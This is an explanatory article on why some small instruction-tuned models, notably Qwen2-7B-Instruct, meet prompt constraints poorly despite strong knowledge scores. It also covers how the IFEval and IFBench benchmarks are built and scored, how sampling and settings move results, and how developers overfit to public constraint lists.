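# Instruction-following weakness in small instruction-tuned models and how it is measured

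## What instruction following is, and a 7B model that lacked it

A language model follows instructions when its output meets every requirement, or constraint, in the prompt, such as a word limit, a file format, a banned word, or the language of the reply. This is different from being correct or helpful. A model can summarise a report accurately but still write 180 words when the prompt allowed 100.

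Instruction following matters especially for small models, here meaning those with about 1 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). People run them on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card, and often build them into other software, where a reply in the wrong format can break the next step. In 2024 a few small models answered exam questions and wrote code better than their rivals but failed to follow simple constraints far more often. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the clearest example.

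### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, usually called "weights" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), make up nearly all of a model's parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters (7B), stored at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. That is why the 7B model in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) can run on a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

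Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, across an enormous body of text. Qwen2-7B's pretraining used more than 7 trillion tokens. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from this stage, but this stage does not teach it to follow requests. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) explain in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* that pretraining mainly teaches a model to produce plausible continuations. On a web page, a plausible continuation of one question may be another question.

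The next stages turn the pretrained model into an instruction-tuned one, which answers users. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the method that much later work adapted. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them using about 13,000 prompts, a step called instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

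Training on rankings is called preference training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this in fewer steps by training the model directly on pairs of a better and a worse response, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The Qwen2 team trained its models on more than 500,000 example responses and then applied DPO.

The 2022 results already gave reason to doubt that larger models necessarily follow instructions better. Ouyang's contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tuned models also followed explicit constraints more reliably. Most of this evidence concerns human preference, a looser measure than counting met constraints, but it shows fairly clearly that training after pretraining can matter more than a hundredfold difference in parameters.

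### Three ways to fail one prompt

Suppose a prompt reads, "How many hours are there in February of a leap year? Write the multiplication on one line, with nothing before or after it." The right output is 29 × 24 = 696. Here are three wrong outputs.

| Output | Days in the month | Arithmetic | Required form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 24 = 672 | wrong | right | right |
| 29 × 24 = 686 | right | wrong | right |
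| Good question! A leap-year February has 29 days, so that makes 29 × 24 = 696 hours. | right | right | wrong |

The first output shows a gap in knowledge. The second contains the right fact but gets the calculation wrong, which is a failure of execution. Task competence, the ability to solve a problem when it is posed in the usual way, requires both knowledge and execution. Only the third output is a failure of instruction following. A person reading it would hardly mind, but a program that accepts only one line of arithmetic would reject it.

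A test's result therefore depends on what its grader checks. A grader that searches for "696" anywhere in the text passes only the third output, while one that checks only the form passes the other two. The two graders could rank a pair of models in opposite orders without either making an error.

Real tests also separate following an instruction from answering correctly. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a prompt that asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. Their program checks only the word count, so it would pass an answer that named the wrong man. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions internally, uses two scores. One requires the exact right answer. The other, "instructional accuracy", accepts any answer of the kind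 the instruction called for, so a wrong city still counts when the question was about a capital.

The distinction matters more when the model works as an agent, calling tools (such as a search engine or a program that runs code), reading the results and deciding what to do next. Often nobody reads the intermediate steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) graded agents separately on reaching the goal and on following instructions. Goal scores were close together, but instruction scores varied more, with models such as Kimi K2.6 roughly 20 to 30 points behind the strongest. These were not mainly small models, so the split is not unique to 7B models. An agent that completes the immediate task but ignores an instruction can leave behind code that is unsafe, slow or hard to reuse.

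### Qwen2-7B-Instruct, July 2024

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them, and the score is usually the percentage of items passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such scores often overstate practical usefulness. It describes current abilities as "jagged" because the same system excels on difficult tests but fails at some basic tasks. The Qwen2 report gives an example of this when it compares Qwen2-7B-Instruct with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of nearly the same size ("Instruct" marks the instruction-tuned version).

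| Test | What it asks | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass tests | 79.9 | 62.2 |
| MATH | Solve high-school competition problems | 52.9 | 30.0 |
| IFEval | Meet every checkable constraint in the prompt | 54.7 | 72.1 |

IFEval, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraints, such as "no commas" or "450 to 500 words", that a short program can check. The figures here are strict prompt-level scores, which count a prompt as passed only if the output, exactly as written, meets every constraint in the prompt.

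The Qwen model satisfied about 296 prompts and the Llama model about 390. With so many prompts, luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If each prompt counts as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ on n prompts is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n], which is about 2.9 points here. The gap of 17.4 points is six times that.

Yang and colleagues list fourteen tests for this pair, and the Qwen model leads on twelve. Its other loss is on the coding test MBPP, by 67.2 to 67.9. It leads by 8.41 to 8.05 on MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers in short conversations from 1 to 10. The model that broke more constraints therefore scored higher for general quality, and someone choosing between the two by reading a few dozen answers might well have missed the problem.

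Test questions that leaked into Qwen's training data could have inflated the coding and mathematics scores, so the Qwen team flagged any test item that shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data. They flagged 75 percent of HumanEval, but judged most of those items to be false alarms caused by common code snippets that give no real help. The 7B model scored 87.8 on the unflagged HumanEval items, higher than on the full test. On IFEval, the team flagged 0.9 percent of items, and excluding them lowered the score only from 54.7 to 53.7. Leakage that this check can detect does not explain the gap between the model's coding and mathematics scores and its instruction-following score.

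The team wrote that the model "greatly falls behind the competitor" in instruction following, and they planned to improve it with better post-training data (data for the stages after pretraining). Their pipeline already used language models to write small Python functions that checked responses against constraints such as a length limit. The 7B model had also improved a good deal on its predecessor, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which scored 38.3 on IFEval.

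Within the Qwen2 family, IFEval scores rise with parameter count: 20.0 at 0.5B, 29.0 at 1.5B, 54.7 at 7B, 59.9 at 57B and 77.6 at 72B. The largest model did not share the weakness, and scored slightly above Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at 77.3, a difference of less than two prompts. But the 57B model, which the Qwen team built by expanding the 7B one and which uses only 14 billion parameters for any given token, scored 12 points below Meta's 8B model. GLM-4-9B-Chat, another small model in the same comparison, scored 72.4 on MMLU and 69.0 on IFEval. Small models of mid-2024 could therefore combine knowledge with instruction following, but Qwen2's 7B model had the knowledge and did not follow instructions well enough.

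### An earlier case and a later one

The same split had appeared in March 2024 in the *InternLM2 Technical Report*. InternLM2-Chat-7B beat Mistral-7B-Instruct on MMLU (63.7 to 59.2) and HumanEval (59.2 to 35.4) but lost on IFEval (45.9 to 57.9). The larger InternLM2-Chat-20B scored higher than the 7B version on MMLU but lower on IFEval, at 42.2. These IFEval figures average four ways of scoring, so they are not directly comparable with Qwen's.

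The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes how the Qwen team rebuilt its instruction-following data for the next generation of models. Language models wrote instructions along with code to check the responses and tests of that code, and the team kept the responses that passed. The new 7B model scored 71.2 on IFEval, up from 54.7 for the previous one. Scores on an in-house English test of instruction following rose by a similar amount, from 50.5 to 70.0, which suggests that the earlier weakness was not specific to IFEval. It is harder to tell whether the checked data caused these gains, because the team had also more than doubled the pretraining text and changed the reinforcement learning.

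According to the report's text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct outperformed its new rivals on every task except IFEval. These are some of the figures that support that claim. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 48.3 | 52.1 |
| HumanEval | 84.8 | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| MATH | 75.5 | 51.9 | 44.3 |
| IFEval | 71.2 | 75.9 | 70.1 |

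Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leads both rivals on twelve of the thirteen tests. On IFEval, the other test, it trails the Llama model but is slightly ahead of Google's Gemma2-9B-IT, so the exception stated in the text is broader than the table supports.

This second gap is also much less certain than the first. It amounts to about 25 prompts, less than two standard errors by the calculation above. On a multilingual version of IFEval in the same report, the Qwen model scored 74.9 and the Llama model 60.7, with Gemma ahead of both at 77.5. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reverses the order on the original English test, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 69.4 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 64.8, again under strict prompt-level scoring. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's 2024 deficit was large and real, but the way the test was run may partly explain the later one.

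Size looks even less important given the other small models in the December report. MiniCPM3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, scored 68.4 on IFEval, nearly 14 points above Qwen2-7B-Instruct, though it scored slightly lower on MMLU-Pro (43.0 against 44.1).

These findings are now out of date. By July 2026, the method in *STAIF* had brought an 8B model to an average of 92.0 on IFEval. But in the same month, Farajidizaji and Raina found that the smallest Qwen3.5 models usually still picked the correct option in a quiz when told to pick a wrong one.

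### What a person choosing a small model has to ask

Suppose someone wants a small model to read supplier invoices and return the amounts as JSON, a structured text format that other programs can parse. A high MMLU score is weak evidence that the output will parse. A high IFEval score is better evidence, but they still need to know how the tester scored it and whether the model can also follow constraints that weren't in its training data. When an output is wrong, they need to find out whether the model misread the invoice or failed to follow the format, because the remedies differ. They also need to check whether the model still complies when the prompt contains ten constraints instead of one, when it runs to several pages, or when the user changes a requirement halfway through a conversation.

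Better wording or further training might fix a weak result, or the fault might be one that neither can fix. If the model is to act as an agent that can send payments as well as read invoices, the business has to decide which instructions it must never break and what will catch the mistake when it does. The business also has to decide how many failures in a thousand invoices it will accept.

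## Running IFEval and reading its four scores

One run of IFEval produces four scores, which can differ by more than eight points. When Zhou and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, GPT-4's strictest score was 76.9 and its most lenient was 85.4. Papers usually report one of the four, or their average. Anyone comparing two small models has to find out which score each paper used, how the testers ran the models, and whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

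### What is in the test

Zhou and colleagues wanted results that another laboratory could reproduce. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they may disagree about whether a reply has "a funny tone". A language model is cheaper, but its ability limits how accurately it can grade. The team therefore used only constraints that a program can check. The 25 types of constraint fall into nine groups.

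| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word at least twice |
| Language | 1 | Reply only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.P.S" |
| Detectable format | 6 | Put the entire output in JSON |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use lowercase letters only |
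| Start and end | 2 | Wrap the whole reply in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

The simplest way to make a prompt would be to take a request such as "write an essay" and add random constraints. But the constraints might conflict (five paragraphs in under 20 words), and if the wording never varied, a model could do well just by being used to one phrasing. The team worked in four steps to avoid this:

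1. They wrote base prompts and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to the end of each.
2. They used few-shot prompting, which means showing a language model a few worked examples first, to find illogical prompts, and removed those.
3. They used few-shot prompting again to rephrase each remaining prompt.
4. They read and edited the results one by one.

Each prompt comes with a record of its constraint types and their settings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes several of these records. For a blog post of at least 400 words, the record holds the relation "at least" and the number 400. A program counts the words in the model's output and returns true if there are at least 400 and false otherwise. The program for "no commas" searches for a comma. The one for JSON tries to parse the entire output, so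 an output that starts with a friendly opening line fails. The programs use the stored settings, not the wording of the prompt, so they can score an output wrongly when the two disagree.

A model can fail a check because it lacks knowledge rather than because it ignored the instruction. On the full test, for example, a small model that never learned Korean would lose points on prompts that require a reply in Korean. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), which tested a model limited to English and Finnish, dropped the 31 prompts that require a reply in a language other than English and scored the remaining 510.

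### Four ways to count

Suppose there are N prompts, and prompt i has mᵢ constraints. Let fᵢⱼ be 1 if the output for prompt i meets constraint j, and 0 if it does not. Then:

prompt-level accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ (fᵢ₁ × fᵢ₂ × … × fᵢₘᵢ)

instruction-level accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σᵢ mᵢ)

The product in the first formula is 1 only when the output meets every constraint, so the prompt scores 0 if the output misses even one. The second formula counts each constraint separately.

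Testers can compute both scores in a strict or a loose version. Zhou and colleagues found that strict scoring, which checks the output exactly as written, rejects some outputs most people would accept, for example when the model ends an email with the required phrase but puts it in bold, which adds asterisks to the text. Loose scoring allows three edits before the check:

- removing asterisks and similar formatting marks
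- deleting the first line, in case it is something like "Sure, here it is:"
- deleting the last line, in case it is something like "Hope it helps."

The program checks eight versions of the output, made by applying no edit, each edit alone, each pair of edits, and all three together. The constraint counts as met if any version passes. Since the unedited output is one of the eight, a loose score can't be lower than the strict one.

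Here is a small test with three prompts and five constraints.

| Prompt | Output | Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Name two colours of the French flag. Use no commas. | Blue and red. | No commas | pass | pass |
| B. Where is Machu Picchu? Put the entire output in JSON and include the word "Andes". | Line 1: Sure, here it is: Line 2: {"location": "Andes"} | JSON only | fail | pass |
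| | | Includes "Andes" | pass | pass |
| C. Explain in at least 15 words why leaves are green, and end with the phrase "That is all." | Leaves hold chlorophyll, which reflects green light. That is all. | At least 15 words | fail | fail |
| | | Ends with the phrase | pass | pass |

Under strict scoring, only prompt A passes in full, so prompt-level accuracy is 1/3 (33.3 percent). Three of the five constraints pass, so instruction-level accuracy is 60 percent. Under loose scoring, the program deletes the first line of output B, leaving valid JSON. This raises prompt-level accuracy to 2/3 (66.7 percent) and instruction-level accuracy to 4/5 (80 percent). Output C still fails because it has only 10 words, and deleting text cannot make it longer. The average of the four scores is 60 percent.

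Loose scoring also passes some outputs it should reject. Suppose the limit is eight words and the model writes "Leaves look green for one reason." on one line and "They reflect green light." on the next. The output has ten words, but it passes because loose scoring also checks a version without the first line, which has only four. Loose scoring also uses the best version for each constraint separately, so an output can pass in full even if no single version meets all the constraints. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

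The gap between the strict and loose scores still helps diagnose failures. At prompt level, it was 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model. If a small model's loose score is far above its strict score, many of its failures probably come from opening lines and bold type, which a short script can remove. If both scores are equally low, removing them won't fix the problem.

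Together, the prompt-level and instruction-level scores can also show whether a model usually broke one constraint or several in the prompts it failed. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran IFEval on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after further training on 15,011 examples, most of them from a dataset made to teach instruction following. Under strict scoring, the model passed 380 of the 541 prompts (70.24 percent) and met 647 of the 834 constraints (77.58 percent). It therefore broke 187 constraints across 161 failed prompts, so it must have broken exactly one constraint in at least 135 of those prompts.

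### How large a gap has to be

The 541 prompts are a sample of all the prompts someone might have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If p is the share of prompts passed and n the number of prompts, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n]. For the run by Jiang and colleagues, this is √(0.7024 × 0.2976/541), or 1.97 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice that far on each side of the score, from roughly 66.4 to 74.1.

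The 17.4-point gap between Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct is about six standard errors of the difference, far too large to be explained by this noise, but a gap of two points could be. Jiang and colleagues trained four versions of the model on the same data, using different methods for predicting tokens, and these passed 380, 379, 375 and 392 prompts. Their own method scored highest, 2.2 points above ordinary training. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 2.7 points, so the gap could easily be luck.

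But the results are not independent, because both models answered the same prompts. A paired comparison is therefore more precise. Prompts that both models pass or both fail cancel out, leaving only the prompts on which they disagree. If one model alone passes b prompts and the other alone passes c, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √[b + c − (b − c)²/n]/n. Here b − c is 12. If the two models disagreed on 36 prompts (24 against 12), the standard error would be 1.1 points and the gap would just reach the usual two-standard-error threshold. If they disagreed on 100 prompts (56 against 44), it would be 1.8 points and the gap would fall well short. The paper gives only the totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Anyone running IFEval on two models should save the pass or fail result for every prompt, which takes little effort.

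For instruction-level scores, constraints in the same prompt share one output and tend to fail together. The formula treats them as independent, so the error of 1.4 points it gives for n = 834 is probably too small. It is safer to resample whole prompts many times and measure how much the score varies.

Scores from smaller test sets are much noisier. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained on 433 of the IFEval prompts and tested on the other 108. Before that training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 71.2 on the 108 prompts and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.6. Each score has a standard error of around 4 points, and the 9.4-point gap is only about 1.6 times its own standard error by the unpaired formula. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which model follows instructions better, and larger runs have also produced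 conflicting results.

### Settings that move a score

Papers differ in which of the four scores they report. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) reports only strict prompt-level accuracy, as do Dong and colleagues. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four and calls this the standard protocol. Averaging raises the scores of weaker models more. It lifts GPT-4's 2023 result from 76.9 to 81.3 and PaLM 2 S's from 43.1 to 51.2, which narrows the gap between them by almost four points.

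The names of the scores also vary between papers. Li and colleagues use "instruction" to mean a whole prompt, so their instruction accuracy is what Zhou and colleagues call prompt-level accuracy. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* uses "instance-level" to mean instruction-level.

Several other choices about how to run the model can each change the result. Few papers describe them as clearly as *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which specifies most of them: each model's own chat template, greedy decoding, at most 1,280 new tokens, and the average of the four scores.

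A chat template is the set of markers that a developer puts around the user's message and the reply during instruction tuning. Without it, the model receives text unlike anything in that stage of training and may continue the prompt instead of answering it. Some templates insert a default system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Dong and colleagues tested six settings for this message on a harder version of IFEval. The developer's default usually worked best, and some invented personas lowered scores by up to 8.2 percent. A message urging the model to follow instructions carefully did not help.

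Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which makes a run largely repeatable. Sampling instead draws tokens at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how often less probable ones come up. The choice matters a good deal for small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed 73.0 percent of the prompts in one greedy run by Dong and colleagues. When they sampled ten outputs per prompt at temperature 1, it passed all ten times on only 53.0 percent of the prompts. So for a fair share of prompts, whether this model complies when sampled depends on chance, which a single sampled run can't show.

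The output limit can cause failures that have nothing to do with the model. A reply cut off halfway has no closing quotation mark, required last phrase or valid JSON, though it may pass a maximum word count that the full reply would have exceeded. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the effect of the limit on a different test, where raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 items and made none worse. In another experiment, on 1,319 items, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed almost nothing, and the average output grew by only 2.9 tokens. A generous limit therefore adds little computation, since most outputs end well before it.

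Models in thinking mode write out their reasoning before the answer, so they need a higher output limit. If the reasoning uses up the limit, no answer appears and the item scores zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises testers to count how often outputs hit the limit before trusting any score, and to rerun the test with a higher limit if the share is more than trivial.

A second problem is that the checking programs may treat a model's reasoning as part of its answer. If a model is told to avoid commas and uses them only in its reasoning, it has complied, but a program that checks the full text will mark it as failing. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that a widely used IFEval set-up checked everything a Qwen3 model wrote, including its reasoning. Its researchers removed the reasoning and rescored two trained models at 77.6 and 78.2. They warn against comparing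 these figures with an earlier paper's score for one of the two methods, which came from the old set-up. Including the reasoning can also wrongly raise a score, for example by helping a model meet an instruction to write "at least 400 words".

The choice of software matters less, but it is worth recording. Jiang and colleagues used the official evaluator. *Got Compute, but No Data* and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* used the popular LM Evaluation Harness package. Inspect Evals' *IFEval* is a maintained version built on a modified copy of the official code.

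Published scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give a rough idea of the combined effect of all this. Under strict prompt-level scoring, its developers reported 71.2, *STAIF* reported 69.4, and Dong and colleagues, who had corrected some of the prompts, reported 73.0. The weights were the same, yet the scores span 3.6 points, or about 20 prompts. A gap of that size between two models is therefore weak evidence that one follows instructions better when their scores come from different papers.

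### Faulty prompts

The corrections by Dong and colleagues cover 49 of the 541 prompts, about 9 percent. Most of the faults are mild. In 29 cases the prompt specifies all capitals or all lowercase, but the checker also requires English, which is not in the prompt. A model that replies in English passes anyway.

The serious faults are rarer. In five cases the prompt contradicts its stored settings. One asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker accepts only fewer than six. Six more prompts make demands that no output can meet together, such as repeating a sentence that contains commas while using no commas. Loose scoring can still pass these, because the program may find the repeated sentence in one version of the output and check for commas in another version from which it has deleted that sentence. The team also fixed a letter-counting program that accepted only a to z,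 although one prompt asks for the "#" sign.

A model that followed every instruction could therefore fail about 11 prompts, or 2 points, under strict scoring. This matters little for a 7B model scoring near 70, especially when the model it is compared with is subject to the same faults. It matters more near the top of the scale, where GPT-5 scored 95.9 on the corrected prompts. There, a one-point difference between two models may depend on which one happened to satisfy a broken check.

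### Rewording the prompts

On average, IFEval scores do not seem to depend on the exact wording of the prompts. If they did, a good score would mean less. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports a test in which a language model rewrote every IFEval prompt to put the task first and then list the constraints. The tested model's two accuracy scores fell only slightly, from 74.4 to 73.5 and from 82.1 to 81.5.

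A model's average score can stay stable while many of its results on individual prompts change, if gains on some prompts offset losses on others. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ to detect such changes. They kept each of the 541 prompts and added nine variants of it. Three are paraphrases. Three add a compatible constraint, which the program does not score. The last three slightly alter the constraint or the task, for example by requiring around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model gets credit for a set of ten prompts only if it passes all of them.

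| Model | Original prompt, one greedy run | Original prompt, all ten sampled outputs | All ten prompts in IFEval++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Requiring ten passes out of ten will lower any score, so the fairer comparison is between the last two columns. Changing the prompt lowers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by 18 points more than random sampling does. This probably understates the effect, because the IFEval++ runs used greedy decoding and so had little randomness. However, part of the drop may occur because the variants are harder. Most of the 46 models scored best on plain rewording and did worse when the variant added or altered a requirement.

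Smaller models generally lost more. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0 to 22.2, and GPT-5 from 95.9 to 78.4. But size was not decisive, since Qwen3-4B scored well above the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in every column. Some rankings also changed. Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval and 7th on IFEval++.

In a separate experiment on 48 prompts with word limits, the same team varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten and tested Qwen3-8B on each version. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many of the outputs fail, even though the second limit is easier to meet.

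Scores on some types of constraint drop far more than others when a model has to pass all ten prompts. Averaged over six much larger models, the score for including a title fell only from 99.1 to 96.0, while the score for writing entirely in capitals fell from 79.7 to 38.7 and the score for JSON output fell from 92.5 to 56.8. Someone who needs a small model to return invoice data as JSON would learn more from its pass rate on JSON constraints over many wordings than from any of the four overall scores.

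## Checking whether a high score carries over to new instructions

A model can score well on IFEval because it follows instructions well in general, or because its developer trained it on IFEval's 25 types of constraint. By 2025 such training was common, and models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test built from constraints that IFEval lacks, and most models scored far lower on it. As of late 2026, a model with 1.7 billion parameters outscores rivals several times its size on both tests, though some of those rivals store much more knowledge. But published IFBench scores for one of the larger models differ by more than 15 points, so the size of the lead depends on whose figures one uses.

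### Why IFEval scores bunched together

IFEval has only 25 constraints and the list is public, so a developer can train a model for the test without copying any of its prompts. The developer can attach one of the constraints to any request, generate several responses and train the model on those that pass. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the most common way developers improved instruction following was to generate data aimed at that skill. For its Nemotron-4 340B model, NVIDIA combined generated requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A search for leaked test questions, like the one the Qwen2 team ran, would miss most of this training because the prompts are new.

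Recent models' IFEval scores are bunched near the top of the scale. Alibaba's Qwen team compares six models, from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, on its page for Qwen3.5-9B (2026). Their IFEval scores run only from 88.2 to 91.5, a spread of less than two standard errors of the difference between two models, while their IFBench scores run from 51.5 to 69.0. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B are practically tied on IFEval, at 88.2 and 88.9, but almost 14 points apart on IFBench, at 65.1 and 51.5.

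There is also little room left above such scores. Given IFEval's faulty prompts, a model at 96 has almost nothing more to gain.

### How IFBench works

Pyatkin and colleagues asked language model users outside the team what kinds of constraint they had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept the 58 that a short Python function could check, which fall into seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. Here are three, each with one way to check it and an output that passes.

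| Constraint | Category | How a program can check it | Output that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write two statements for every question | Ratio | Count the sentences that end in a full stop and those that end in a question mark, and compare | Tea needs hot water. Green tea needs cooler water. How strong do you like it? |
| Make each sentence exactly two words longer than the one before | Sentence | Split the text into sentences, count the words in each and subtract | Cats sleep. They dream of mice. Some wake up hungry at dawn. |
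| Start each sentence with the last word of the previous one | Words | Strip the punctuation and compare the words on either side of each sentence break | Bees make honey. Honey keeps for years. |

These instructions are hard to follow because the model has to keep track of its own output while it writes, although they are easy to understand and need no specialist knowledge. For example, a friendly "Enjoy!" at the end of the text about cats would break the pattern, since it has one word and the rule requires eight.

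The team attached most of the constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They used conversations left out of the collection's public release, so that no developer could have trained on them. Human annotators then checked that each constraint was compatible with its request, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary. The finished test, IFBench, has 300 prompts with at most two constraints each, while an IFEval prompt can have three, so the number of constraints per prompt can't explain why IFBench scores are lower.

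The items in the custom category, by contrast, are complete requests, and a few also require knowledge. One asks for the European capitals north of 45 degrees latitude, sorted from north to south, so the model has to know roughly where the cities are.

IFBench has strict and loose scores, like IFEval, and two settings. In the single-turn setting, the model receives the request and the constraint together. In the multi-turn setting, it receives a request, an answer to it, and then a second request to rewrite that answer to meet a constraint. Most published scores come from the single-turn setting.

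With 300 prompts, IFBench is a noisier test than IFEval. A score of 50 has a standard error of 2.9 points, and a gap between two models near that level must be about 8 points to exceed two standard errors of the difference. IFBench also averages only about five prompts per constraint, too few to show whether a model can handle any particular one.

### Overfitting or harder constraints

TÜLU 3 8B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at Ai2, attribute drops like this to overfitting, where a model does better on the kinds of items it was trained on than on equally hard new ones.

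The drop alone can't establish that, because the items in IFBench are not equally hard and the team deliberately chose challenging constraints. One requires words to alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables, which few people could manage while writing a useful answer. An earlier training stage of the same TÜLU model scored 45.3 on the count category but only 7.0 on the words category, which includes the syllable rule. That difference doesn't establish it either, because the counting constraints are both easier and more like the ones in IFEval.

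Better evidence comes from an experiment that kept the test fixed and changed only the training. Many constraints contain a number, such as the limit in "at most N sentences". The team trained one version of the model with limits from 20 to 40 sentences and tested it with limits from 1 to 20, and separated the training and test ranges for other constraints in the same way. This version consistently scored lower on IFEval than versions trained on the tested range. All versions were given the same test, so difficulty cannot explain the gap, and the model must have partly learned to handle particular numbers.

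The team also trained models on 29 new constraints plus 5 to 25 constraints from IFEval. The models did best on IFEval when training included all 25, but the number of IFEval constraints made much less difference on IFBench. Training on IFEval's constraints therefore mostly improved performance on those same constraints.

Extra difficulty alone should also lower every model's score without changing the ranking much, but the ranking did change. The earlier TÜLU version scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval (81.1 to 74.7) but lower on IFBench (about 25 to 31). The IFBench gap is only 1.7 standard errors, so this reversal is suggestive at best.

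Training on a broad set of constraints did not close the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores. After training on IFEval's 25 constraint types and the 29 new ones, the TÜLU model scored 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench. Its 19-point gain on IFBench indicates that unfamiliarity was holding it back, but the remaining gap of almost 48 points suggests that many of the constraints are hard even after this training. The gain may slightly overstate how well the skill transfers. The team meant to keep the training and test constraints separate, but both lists include the instruction to put a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence.

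Models like TÜLU 3 therefore did overfit, and their IFEval scores overstated how well they followed instructions in general. But an unknown and probably large part of the 53.5-point gap between TÜLU 3's two scores comes from harder constraints rather than overfitting.

Results from much bigger models also suggest that IFBench scores depend heavily on which skills developers choose to train. In an article by Ai2 (2026), Declan Jackson of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis says that training for coding and tool use rarely improves instruction following. In May 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 led the firm's IFBench results at 82.9 percent. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3 and 58.6 percent, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of the firm's ranking for general ability, so IFBench does not simply reward stronger models.

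IFBench could become a less reliable test as developers train for it, as IFEval did. Ai2 published the test's checking code along with the 29 training constraints, so any developer can now train models for it. But it has lasted longer than most tests. According to Jackson, most tests that Artificial Analysis adopts saturate within about six months. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was still only 83.3 percent in November 2026.

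### Small models in late 2026

Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (27 October 2026) compares the company's newest text model, LFM3-1.7B, with one of its earlier models and four from other developers. The table below adds Qwen's own figures for its two models. GPQA Diamond tests knowledge and reasoning with 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates average 65 percent on it.

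| Model | Parameters | Who reported it | IFEval | IFBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7B | Liquid AI | 96.66 | 73.03 | 63.37 |
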